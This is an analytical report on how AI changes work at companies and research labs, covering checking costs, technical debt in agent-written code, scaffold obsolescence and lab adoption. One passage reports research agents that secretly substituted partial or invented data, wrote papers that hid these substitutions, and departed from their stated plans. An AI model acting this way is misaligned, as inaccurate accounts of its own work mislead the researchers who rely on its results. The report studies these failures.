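If checking limits output, a company may have to reorganize before it gains much from AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies, all Anthropic customers, and covers nearly 300 uses of AI. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for variety rather than to represent the economy.

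The study describes problems with both top-down automation, in which managers choose the tools, and bottom-up experimentation, in which employees find their own uses. AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026) reports that one law firm's centrally built automations went almost unused. Cawley's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* (2026) reports that pressure from above can also make workers feel watched. Some experts resisted the automation that required their knowledge.

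Some of the employees' own experiments clearly saved money. One team built a replacement for a product that cost $10,000 a year, and another rebuilt an application that would have cost $250,000 to replace. But someone has to maintain such tools. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) describes an operations director at a large law firm who considered building a recruitment dashboard with AI, worked out the costs and dropped the idea.

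Users can also pass the work of checking to their colleagues. Interviewees used the term "Claude grenades" for long AI-written messages that other people had to decipher, such as seven pages of instructions sent to an IT team. Suppose AI saves the sender half an hour, but five recipients each spend ten minutes working out what the message means. The company loses 20 minutes overall, although the sender would truthfully report saving time.

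The most valuable uses of AI tended to require the most reorganization. Some companies gave one person responsibility for an entire workflow. Others moved staff to work that AI models couldn't do, such as code review, sales judgment and strategic decisions. Tools that fitted into existing routines, such as those that help with presentations, usually brought little benefit. An operations director at a hotel services company said that an individual doesn't have the authority to change how work is done.

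Managers may not know how much time they can reassign. One executive found that employees were reluctant to reveal that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend that time walking their dogs.

Having too much AI output to check was the most frequently mentioned obstacle, with 49 mentions, ahead of employee resistance with 43, the need for expert review and testing with 42, and regulation with four. But checking took up all the time saved in only about 5% of uses, according to figures from The Decoder cited by AI Founders. About 55% of uses increased output or improved quality, and 19% had brought no business value so far, including the 5% where checking took up all the time saved. Checking therefore seems to reduce the benefit of AI often but rarely eliminate it.

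The interviews can't establish that reorganization caused the higher value. Reorganizing is expensive, so companies probably attempt it mainly for the uses they already expect to be most valuable. Interviewees also judged the value themselves, and those who have just reorganized a department have some reason to call it a success. Still, the pattern fits Elsie Peng's Goldman Sachs analysis of computers, which found that the industries that gained most had invested most in redesigning work.

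### Redesigning a research group

In a research group, much of the potential gain comes from reducing handoffs. Suppose one person designs an experiment, another writes the code and a third analyzes the results. Each step takes a day, with a wait of a day and a half between steps, so the project takes six days. If agents make each step four times faster but the waits stay the same, the project takes 3.75 days, a speedup of 1.6. If one person does all three steps with agents and waits a day and a half for an outside review, the project takes 2.25 days, a speedup of about 2.7.

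This calculation keeps one handoff because an independent reader may notice what the author missed. Removing the other handoffs also has a drawback, since colleagues who pass work to each other can spot mistakes and share what they know. One Anthropic employee observed that asking Claude for help instead of a colleague means losing a chance to work with that colleague.

Roles also change. At Anthropic, a product design team that wrote short website text began using AI for that work, then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees who had been there at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in any given month of 2026 than in 2025. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and the ability to work independently. Coordination still takes time. Technical staff who don't manage anyone spend 16% more time in meetings than a year ago, possibly because they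 now do more strategic work that requires more discussion.

Agents also let a group run more experiments in parallel, if it has the compute. Anthropic reports that its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so someone has to choose among them.

Choosing ideas well matters because running more experiments also produces more false successes. Suppose a group tests 100 ideas, of which 10 work. Its experiments detect 80% of the good ideas and wrongly approve 5% of the bad ones. The group will see about 12 or 13 apparent successes, 36% of them false. If agents make testing so easy that the group tries weaker ideas, of which only 2 in 100 work, about 75% of the apparent successes will be false.

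Repeating each apparent success would remove most of the false ones and would take only 13 or so extra runs in the first case. But this works only if the errors are due to chance. If a bug in an agent's code makes an idea look good, running it again will produce the same wrong result. Someone has to read the code or have it rewritten independently, which brings back the work of checking.

AI models could help researchers choose what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and had Claude models suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, given how each session ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's actual choice. It rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated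 the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. A group that always followed the model would avoid some detours but would also abandon many good decisions, and it is hard to tell at the time which decisions are good.

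## Technical debt from AI-generated research code

Code that passes review can still cause trouble months later. If it was quick to write but is hard to maintain, the team saves time at first and then spends extra time on each later change. Programmers call this future work technical debt.

AI-written code can add to the work caused by technical debt in several ways. An agent that misses a project's existing function for loading data may write another one, and once there are ten, developers have to make any correction in all ten. Needlessly complex code takes longer to read and is easier to break. With weak tests, a change can damage another part of the program unnoticed. And if an agent wrote the code and a colleague only skimmed it, the next person to change it has nobody to ask about it.

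Machine learning systems had technical debt long before AI agents. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that it is dangerous to treat quick wins as free, because real systems commonly incur massive maintenance costs. Some of the causes they list are hard to see in the code. One is entanglement, in which changing one input to a model alters how the model uses all the others. Another is undeclared consumers, programs that rely on a system's output without its owners' knowledge. In that case, a researcher who rescales a saved score could change the results of another team's experiment.

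### What happens after merging

Much of the evidence comes from public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. It is the source of the two-month gain in speed mentioned earlier.

| Measure | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
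| Commits | +3%, not significant |
| Lines of code added | +29% |
| Warnings from automatic code checkers | +30% |
| Code complexity | +42% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7%, not significant |

Commits rose by 55% in the first month after projects adopted Cursor and by 14.5% in the second, with no significant gain after that. Warnings and complexity also rose and stayed high, mostly because the projects had more code. After adjusting for codebase size, projects using Cursor were about 9% more complex than the others but did not have more warnings.

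Complexity did slow later work, but technical debt alone probably doesn't explain why the speed gain disappeared. He et al. estimate that complexity would have had to increase roughly threefold to cancel the gain. They suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Projects did speed up in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, traced individual changes instead of whole projects. They ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each of 302,600 commits from 6,299 projects. Every commit carried an explicit sign of an AI tool. The commits introduced 484,366 issues. Only 9% of commits introduced any, and those averaged more than 17 each. About 89% of the issues were code smells, patterns that make code harder to understand or change but don't necessarily make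 it fail.

Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project. The study has no comparison with human code, so it is hard to say whether that is a lot. The same AI commits removed 439,817 code smells and added 432,748, which left the code slightly cleaner by this measure, but they added more correctness and security problems than they fixed.

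*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, May 2026) tracked 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. In the first month, developers changed the agents' files about half as often, although the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Bug fixes made up 12% of later commits to the agents' files and 17% of those to the files created by people.

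This could mean that the agents' code needed less repair. But Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may have avoided code they found hard to understand, or that some of the files may have been little used. When the agents' files did need work, people made 83% of the commits.

In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan a more direct test. They will have AI agents redo fixes that people made before 2021 and compare the technical debt in the two versions. Despite the title, they have so far published only the plan and their hypotheses.

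### Whether agents can build on their own code

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks twice, once building on human code and once on agent code. They tested four older models on four benchmarks. Agents did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Subtler changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted the difference better than standard measures of complexity, which mostly failed to explain it.

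*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang et al., 2026) found a smaller average loss of 5.6 points and traced the loss to faults in the code that agents inherited from their own earlier work. Two-thirds of these inherited codebases were already failing at least one earlier test. The loss disappeared when the inherited code passed all those tests and the next task was not already solved.

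Newer models show the same pattern. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 consecutive requests. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. When the earlier code had passed hidden tests, agents succeeded only about 1 percentage point less often on agent-written code than on human-written code. They failed the next request about twice as often when the earlier code contained an undetected mistake.

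Undetected errors seem to affect an agent's later work much more than untidy code does. Good tests are more worthwhile than asking agents to write more elegantly, and a review by another agent is a poor substitute for tests. Agents asked to judge whether finished code was correct were right only 53% of the time, whereas telling an agent that its work had failed and giving it one chance to repair it raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

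People may need tidier code than agents do. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) reports that code became more complex and repetitive as agents kept extending it, and that better prompts improved the starting quality but did not stop the decline. It is less clear whether this slows people down. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomized trial with earlier AI assistants, found no reliable evidence that other developers were faster or slower at changing AI-assisted code by hand.

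### Agents as repairers of code

Anthropic says many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed. The company expected Claude's code to surpass human code within a year. These are impressions rather than measurements, and because Claude writes most of the code, staff have fewer recent human examples to compare it with.

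Agents can also reduce existing technical debt. The engineer who oversaw Claude's 800-plus fixes in April 2026 estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, which is roughly one fix per working day. People are slow at this work because they have to learn unfamiliar code before they can repair it.

OpenAI's team that built a product entirely with Codex had to deal with technical debt from the start. Codex copied patterns already in the codebase, including bad ones. According to Lopopolo, the engineers used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up. They then wrote their standards into the codebase as rules, such as using shared functions instead of writing new ones, and had agents regularly look for violations and propose fixes. An engineer can review most of the fixes in under a minute. The team does not yet know how coherent the overall design will remain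 over several years.

### How upkeep reduces a gain in speed

Suppose a team has 100 working days a month for a shared research codebase. Each new feature takes *a* days to build and then needs *m* days of upkeep every month. Upkeep comes first, so the time left for building shrinks as features accumulate. After *t* months, the number of new features per month is

n(t) = (100 / a) · e^(−m·t / a)

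A feature takes two days to build by hand and one day with AI. The hand-built version needs 0.02 working days of upkeep a month, or about 10 minutes.

| Features built per month | At the start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 50 | 44 | 39 |
| With AI, same upkeep per feature | 100 | 79 | 62 |
| With AI, twice the upkeep | 100 | 62 | 38 |
| With AI, twice the upkeep for a year, then half | 100 | 62, rising to 90 | 80 |

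Even if AI-written features need no more upkeep than other features, the team's lead falls from 2 times to about 1.6 times, because the team accumulates features to maintain twice as fast. If AI-written features need twice the upkeep, the lead is gone after 23 months.

In the last row, better agents arrive after a year and cut upkeep by three-quarters, to half that of hand-written code. The team immediately regains almost 29 days a month, because repairs take less time on old features as well as new ones. A lab whose models improve quickly may therefore avoid the worst of the decline.

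Putting off a cleanup can save time, although Lopopolo compares technical debt to a high-interest loan and recommends paying it down continuously. Suppose a cleanup would take 10 days now, and the team loses one day a month to the mess. If a model due in four months will cut the cleanup to two days, waiting takes six days in total, four lost to the mess and two spent on the cleanup. If the team loses three days a month, waiting takes 14, and the team should clean up now.

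### What is different about research code

Evidence from public projects only partly applies to a frontier lab. The median project in the Cursor study had three contributors, and many of the commits and files in these studies came from models now more than a year old. A lab has paid reviewers and better models, so it probably catches more defects before merging. The finding about undetected mistakes is more likely to apply to a lab, because Cuadron and Gupta saw it in every model they tested.

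*scicode-lint* (2026) describes how bugs in research code can also go unnoticed because they produce plausible but wrong results. A common one is data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training and makes a model look better than it is. The paper cites a 2023 count by Kapoor and Narayanan, which found leakage errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields, so people were making this mistake well before coding agents were common.

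AI-written code could make such errors more frequent. Liu and colleagues found that its most common flaw, with 41,374 cases, was catching errors too broadly, which can hide them. Such code could skip every data file that fails to load and train the model on the rest. The researcher would see only a slightly lower score and might conclude that the idea was bad.

The faster a team runs experiments, the more results a silent error can affect before anyone notices it. If a team runs 20 experiments a week with a faulty evaluation script and discovers the fault after three weeks, it has 60 doubtful results. At four times the pace, it has 240. An agent may correct the script in minutes, but repeating the experiments takes compute, and the team may already have dropped good ideas because of the false results. Making code easier to repair therefore does little to reduce this part of the technical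 debt.

Studies of agents that do machine learning research have found related problems. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested two automated research systems. One, The AI Scientist v2, often used only part of a dataset or made up new data, even though it had been told how to load the full set. The other, Agent Laboratory, wrote papers that failed to disclose similar substitutions. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that experiments departed from the agent's own plan in 18% of cases for Claude Code, 21% for Codex and 33% for Kimi Code. Someone who read only the finished paper would miss most of these departures.

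Agents sometimes catch people's errors too. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), one agent found that a researcher's code produced invalid gradients (the values used to adjust a model during training) at a particular starting point, and documented a fix.

Much research code is also used only briefly. A script that makes one chart can be untidy as long as the chart is right, and an agent can often write a new script faster than a person could understand the old one. Static checkers count the same flaws in any file, so they would overstate the debt in such code.

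A temporary script can become a permanent shared tool without being tested as one, for example when a colleague copies it and another team starts using its output. Anthropic says its leadership estimates that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code when scripts and experimental code are included. Scripts that people share without merging may never reach the company's automated reviewer.

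## How new models make earlier workflow investments obsolete

Intangible investments in AI workflows depreciate, much as machines do, because teams build prompts, scaffolds and habits around the weaknesses of a particular model. When the next model lacks those weaknesses, or behaves differently in some other way, part of that work becomes useless, even if the code is tidy and well tested.

An engineer at Anthropic describes working on a scaffold for having Claude build whole applications over several hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it neared the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. The scaffold therefore cleared the window from time to time and started a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Claude Opus 4.5 largely didn't have this problem, so the engineer dropped the resets. A later version of the scaffold split the work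 into sprints of one feature each, and Claude Opus 4.6 made those unnecessary too. Opus 4.6 came out little more than four months after Sonnet 4.5.

Finding out which parts were no longer needed also took work. The engineer first cut the scaffold back radically, but then couldn't match the earlier results or tell which of the missing parts mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. Teams can easily neglect this job because, as tianpan.co's *The Scaffolding Audit* (2026) points out, an unnecessary workaround causes no error, unlike a broken component. An old workaround can also restrict a new model to its predecessor's methods. Vasantha's *Keep the model in the driver's seat* describes a company that, whenever a new model ships, searches its agent code for logic to delete.

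### When an investment pays for itself

Suppose a workflow investment costs C researcher-weeks and then saves g researcher-weeks every week. It pays for itself only if its useful life L satisfies

L > C / g

For example, if a team of 10 spends 12 researcher-weeks building a scaffold that saves each member four hours a week, the team saves 40 hours, or one researcher-week, every week. The scaffold has to stay useful for more than 12 weeks to save more time than it took to build.

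| | Useful for six weeks | Useful for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-weeks saved | 6 | 26 |
| Net result | −6 | +14 |
| Net result if building takes up the first four weeks | −10 | +10 |

The last row applies when a team starts building on the day a model comes out. A slow build adds wage costs and also leaves the team less time to use the workflow before the next model arrives.

The number of users matters as much as the useful life. If 50 researchers shared the same scaffold, it would save five researcher-weeks each week and make up for the time invested in it in two and a half weeks. A large lab can therefore justify tools that would be a waste of time for a small team, if its researchers work similarly enough to share them.

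### Waiting for the next model

A team can also put off building until the next model arrives. Suppose that model is w weeks away and has a probability q of making the scaffold unnecessary. Building now saves g·w researcher-weeks before the release. Waiting avoids the cost C with probability q. If the team would build the scaffold later anyway should the weakness remain, it should build now only if

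g·w > q·C

If the next model is due in six weeks, building now saves the team of 10 six researcher-weeks. Waiting is better only if that model is more than 50% likely to remove the weakness. If the release is two weeks away, a 17% chance is enough to justify waiting.

When releases are evenly spaced and each has the same chance of making the scaffold obsolete, the scaffold's expected useful life is w/q, where w is the time between releases and q is that chance. In this case, this rule becomes the ordinary payback condition. Waiting is worth considering separately when the next release is unusually close or unusually likely to fix the problem.

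Waiting can also make sense if the next model will make the scaffold easier to build. Suppose it would halve the work from 12 researcher-weeks to six and has a 25% chance of making the scaffold unnecessary. The expected work after waiting is 0.75 × 6, or 4.5 researcher-weeks. That saves 7.5 researcher-weeks compared with building now, more than the six lost in the meantime. After one halving, waiting for another would save only 3.75 researcher-weeks, so the team should then build.

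Costs could fall much further if software built the scaffolds. According to *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026), each new model or task still requires a custom scaffold. The paper describes a system that assembles scaffolds from standard parts and revises them using records of what agents did.

### How often models change

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets the earliest retirement date of each current model a year after its release, so the release dates can be inferred. Opus 4.6 came out on February 5, 2026. Opus 4.7 followed after 70 days, Opus 4.8 after another 42, Opus 5 after 57 and Opus 5.5 after 60. The six-week useful life in the example matches the shortest of these gaps, and a six-month life would span about three releases.

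Counting every major model makes the pace look faster. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, calculates that Anthropic's average gap between models fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first part of 2026. OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. Segreto cautions that part of the change came from switching to smaller, more frequent updates, a switch that a company can make only once. A small update is also less likely to make a scaffold obsolete. If models arrived every 29 days and one in four made a given scaffold unnecessary, the scaffold would last almost 17 weeks on average, long enough for the team of 10 to recover its costs.

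Companies stop serving a model, or retire it, much later. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 in June 2026, about 13 months after its release, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on December 11, about 16 months after its release. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for public models. OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its main models and three for specialized versions, but preview models may get as little as two weeks.

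Customers have no choice about this migration. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of the company's automation software that any workflow still calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Changing the model's name in a workflow may not be enough to keep it running, because Anthropic's newer models reject non-default values of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Anthropic tells developers to use prompts instead. Customers who have fine-tuned an OpenAI model, meaning trained it further on their own examples, lose their version when OpenAI shuts down the original.

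Replacing a model can disrupt some users' work without producing any error messages. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after withdrawing it, partly because some paying users said they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model (OpenAI, 2026).

A frontier lab owns its models, so it doesn't have to follow its public retirement schedule internally. But Anthropic says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones, and keeping an old model running to support an old internal tool would use some of that capacity.

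### What expires and what lasts

The parts of a workflow depreciate at very different rates.

| Investment | After a better model arrives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Workarounds for a weakness | Often useless | Context resets |
| Step-by-step control code | Often useless, sometimes harmful | One-feature sprints |
| Fine-tuned models | Tied to the original model | OpenAI's customer versions |
| Review by a second agent | Useful only on harder tasks | The Anthropic engineer's evaluator |
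| Documentation | Still useful if kept current | Reasons for rejecting an approach |
| Tests and evaluation sets | Still useful until models pass nearly all of them | Checks on a training script |
| Access systems | Still useful, sometimes with changes | Isolated environments and credential storage |

The second agent, the evaluator, became only partly obsolete. It clicked through each finished application looking for bugs, and the engineer had adjusted it over several rounds to make it strict enough. With Opus 4.5, it found significant problems throughout the work. Opus 4.6 handled many of the same tasks reliably alone, so on those the evaluator only added cost, but it still helped on the most difficult parts. Its value therefore depended on whether people gave the new model harder work.

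Tests can become more valuable as models improve, because an agent that works overnight needs some way to find its mistakes while it runs. A thorough test suite is of little use to an agent that can run for only 10 minutes. Documentation also keeps its value, since even a much better model has no access to decisions that nobody wrote down.

These assets last longest when the team keeps them in a form it controls. OpenAI set November 30, 2026, as the shutdown date for its evaluation dashboard, its stored prompts and Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents. Customers who had kept test cases there had to move them, even though the cases were as useful as before.

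Anthropic has tried to design agent infrastructure that can adapt as models change. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that separates the scaffold, the log of each session, and the environment where Claude runs code, so that engineers can replace one without rebuilding the others. The service also keeps credentials where code written by Claude can't reach them. Giving an agent a login with narrow permissions is simpler, but it assumes the agent could do little with that login, which may not be true of a more capable model.

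Even infrastructure that isn't tied to any one model can become inadequate if agents produce enough work. Anthropic spent five months moving to its own system for storing and merging code after the number of merges per day grew more than tenfold. Five months would be far too long to spend on a fix for one model's habits, but this system should still be useful after those habits change.

### How much a scaffold adds in the first place

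If a scaffold saves little time, how long it stays useful hardly matters. Latent Space argues that scaffolds still add a lot. In one comparison, a model scored between 52.4 and 76.2 on the same 106 tasks, depending on the scaffold. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, from 13.3% to 38.3% by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history.

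Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, argue that many comparisons of models and scaffolds are hard to interpret because they run each combination only once. They tested seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds and repeated some runs unchanged. On 45 difficult software tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, roughly the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. No scaffold was consistently best. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38 of the 45 tasks in all three, although one gives the model little more than a command line. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold. With the model held fixed, the releases brought no significant gain in score and nearly doubled the amount of text processed.

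Some weaker models did depend on the scaffold. On a larger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in one scaffold, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had been cut off. A different model scored 14 points higher in that same scaffold than in another. A scaffold that a team carefully tunes for one model could therefore be wrong for the next.

All three products were general-purpose, and the main tasks were self-contained bug fixes. A scaffold that gives an agent access to a lab's own experiments could add far more, because even a highly skilled agent can't make up for missing logs. The results suggest that a lab should limit elaborate control code around a strong model and focus instead on tests and access to its experiments.

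### Gains that need no new workflow

A METR pilot published on November 30, 2026, comes close to measuring what a new model adds by itself. It randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out four months after Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8x.

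A better workflow would have had to cut working time by 45% to match that gain with Opus 4.6. Few of the workflow changes described so far save nearly that much. Eight hours is also too short to reorganize a team, so most of the gain probably came from the model, though participants may have used skills and tools they already had.

The task favored agents because an agent can time the script after each change and keep whatever helps. The gain might be much smaller for an experiment whose result takes a week and is open to interpretation. Because the task was fixed, the pilot also excludes any benefit from attempting more ambitious work. In a summary of its earlier work on task substitution, METR notes that uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and the change in the value of the work can differ substantially. The pilot measures only uplift on old tasks, and only relative to an older model.

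Evidence from everyday programming is less encouraging. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off all access to Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption to compare 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8. Having Fable 5 raised the share of code changes merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across six model upgrades in 2026, developers who switched merged 2.4% more changes a week than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

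Hua's measures could easily miss a real benefit. Developers were already merging about 95% of their changes before the upgrades, mostly without anyone else's approval, so the merge rate had little room to rise. The number of merged changes doesn't show how long each took or how difficult it was.

Hua suspects that people mostly give agents work the older model could already do. The descriptions of their changes, the number of files mentioned and the share of new features stayed about the same after upgrades. The comparison covers only the week before and the week after each release, which leaves little time to discover what a new model can do. Hua's developers also had to change their own habits before a stronger model could make much difference, whereas METR's participants were given a demanding task.

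### Whether companies can ever catch up

Some people conclude from this turnover that organizations will fall further behind. Segreto predicts that AI companies will release models daily long before the rest of the world can absorb them weekly. Others expect better models to make most integration work unnecessary. Arize reports that Jerry Liu, a co-founder of LlamaIndex, known for software that connects models to data, now thinks the era of scaffolding is ending because models can make sense of messy data without it.

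The case for little or no integration is strongest for workarounds and control code. But Liu still expects the quality of the information a model receives to matter, and someone has to provide that information. New models also create new uses for scaffolds. After considerable trial and error, the Anthropic engineer who removed the sprints later wrote prompts that got Claude to build working agents into its applications. *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks* (Bob, 2026) quotes the engineer's view that the range of interesting scaffolds moves rather than shrinks as models improve.

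Whether a team saves more time than it invests depends largely on how much of its work each new model makes obsolete. Suppose the team of 10 gets a new model every eight weeks, roughly the average gap between Opus releases in 2026. Its 12-researcher-week investment saves eight researcher-weeks before the next release, leaving a net loss of four. If a third of the investment then becomes obsolete, repairing it takes four researcher-weeks and the tool saves another eight, so the team breaks even by the following release and gains four researcher-weeks in every cycle after that. If the whole investment became obsolete each time, the team would spend 12 researcher-weeks to save eight in every cycle, and it would do better to use each new model as released, without building anything around it.

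## Why frontier labs may adopt AI faster than other organizations

A frontier lab can start using its own models before they go on sale, while a company that buys access to a model has to wait for its release, approve its use and work out what it is good for. Lab researchers also work mostly on computers, where today's models are most useful. But the need to protect secrets, code that no outsider has seen, and experiments that need the same chips as agents can slow adoption at labs.

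### How much scientists use AI

Many scientists now use AI, but often only as a chatbot, so adoption figures depend on what counts as use. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that, of 1,260 social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026, 81% had tried a chatbot in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use agents.

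Three larger studies appeared between September and November 2026, all involving companies that sell AI. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examines how researchers use Claude. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Google and the research group MIT FutureTech, uses data from Google's Gemini.

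| | Anthropic | Liao and colleagues (OpenAI) | Codreanu and colleagues (Google and MIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data | 207,000 research sessions | Over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists | About 15 million Gemini interactions, filtered for scientific work |
| Scientists surveyed | 528 | 251 | Over 600 |
| Main uses | Data analysis, writing | Reading, writing | Analysis, coding, preparing manuscripts |
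| Estimated gain | About 2 times the output in computing, according to an economic model | Work done about 1.9 times as efficiently, by scientists' own estimate | Nearly 7 hours saved a week, by scientists' own estimate |

The two self-reported gains are easier to reconcile than they look. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) explains that the 1.9 figure refers to work of equal quality. At that rate, a scientist who used AI only on work that would otherwise take about 15 hours a week would save 7 hours.

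Both gains may be overstated. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who says that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. Everyone in OpenAI's sample had signed up for an AI program. Even so, about 45% of those surveyed said that time spent checking or correcting answers limited the value of AI. OpenAI's finding that 98% expect AI to speed up discovery comes from a hypothetical question about a discovery that would take 10 years without AI, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes that the answers are expectations, not observed acceleration.

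Nearly half of the scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed use AI every day, but daily use can still consist mostly of short tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for academic researchers* found that tasks that would take a person four hours or more made up nearly 7% of requests from the heaviest users in each scientific field and 3.5% of requests from other scientists.

### Whether low use means slow adoption

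Scientists may not use AI for a task because they are slow to adopt it or because it can't do the task. Anthropic's study helps separate these explanations by comparing use with capability. It used a language model to rate how well AI could do each of several thousand research tasks, then compared each task's share of Claude sessions with its share of researchers' time. *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the share of Claude sessions spent on tasks in the top fifth for capability was about twice those tasks' share of research time, and on Claude Code it was four times. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박, 2026) adds that researchers hardly used Claude for the bottom fifth, which includes most physical tasks.

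Much of the low use of AI in laboratory sciences therefore looks like a limit of the technology. Its low use for coming up with ideas is harder to explain. This activity takes up 7.1% of research time, and the surveyed scientists ranked it as the most important for their results, yet it accounted for only 4.2% of Claude sessions and 2.1% of Claude Code sessions. Anthropic suggests that scientists may develop ideas during sessions that its software labeled as something else, may prefer to do this part themselves, or may consider AI poor at it. Only the second explanation clearly involves people choosing not to use a capability that exists.

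The comparison is rough because a language model also sorted the sessions. In a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts, it identified the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69%. These errors should affect broad patterns less than figures for single tasks.

In the same data, researchers in AI and machine learning account for 5.0% of Claude research sessions and 15.2% of those on Claude Code, the latter almost 13 times their 1.2% share of the world's researchers. The data covers people on personal plans, wherever they work. Part of frontier labs' apparent advantage in adoption is therefore shared by the whole field, whose work is digital and whose members can already program.

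Anthropic's economic model estimates how much today's models could add to output if everyone adopted them. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports results of 1.96 times current output in computing and 1.41 times in chemistry. The computing figure is close to METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, but their similarity is a reason not to assume that a lab with no adoption lag would progress many times faster.

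### Advantages of building the model

Frontier labs' clearest advantage is early access to models. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on April 7. With the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, a six-week lead means a horizon about 30% longer on average. Customers waiting for general release were at least four months behind, which on the same trend more than doubles the difference in horizon. The practice has continued, and 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026) reports that by early November, staff had already tried an unreleased model that finished training in October.

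Staff also seem to benefit from a new model quickly. Within those first six weeks, respondents to an internal survey put their coding uplift at about 4 times on average. The AI Futures Project thinks such estimates are probably too high, but they give no sign that staff needed months to learn to use the model.

A lab also doesn't have to buy its own model. Security checks, legal approval and trials largely determined when the companies in Chen and Stratton's study adopted AI tools. Universities face similar obstacles. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* lists per-person usage limits and the need for institutional agreements as significant barriers to enterprise access. A lab doesn't need a contract to use its own model, although it still has to decide what its agents are allowed to access.

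Frontier labs also have far more money available for compute. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure commitments at $895.4 billion. Most of its employees' AI use would be a negligible share of that sum, though the total also has to cover training and serving customers, and researchers can't yet use chips promised for later years.

Expertise is a more ambiguous advantage. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. People made most of the decisions about what to do but left most decisions about how to do it to Claude. A lab's researchers know both their subject and how models behave, so they should be able to delegate a lot. But delegating more doesn't necessarily save more time, because an expert can also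 do the task quickly by hand. This is one reason the experienced developers in METR's first trial lost time.

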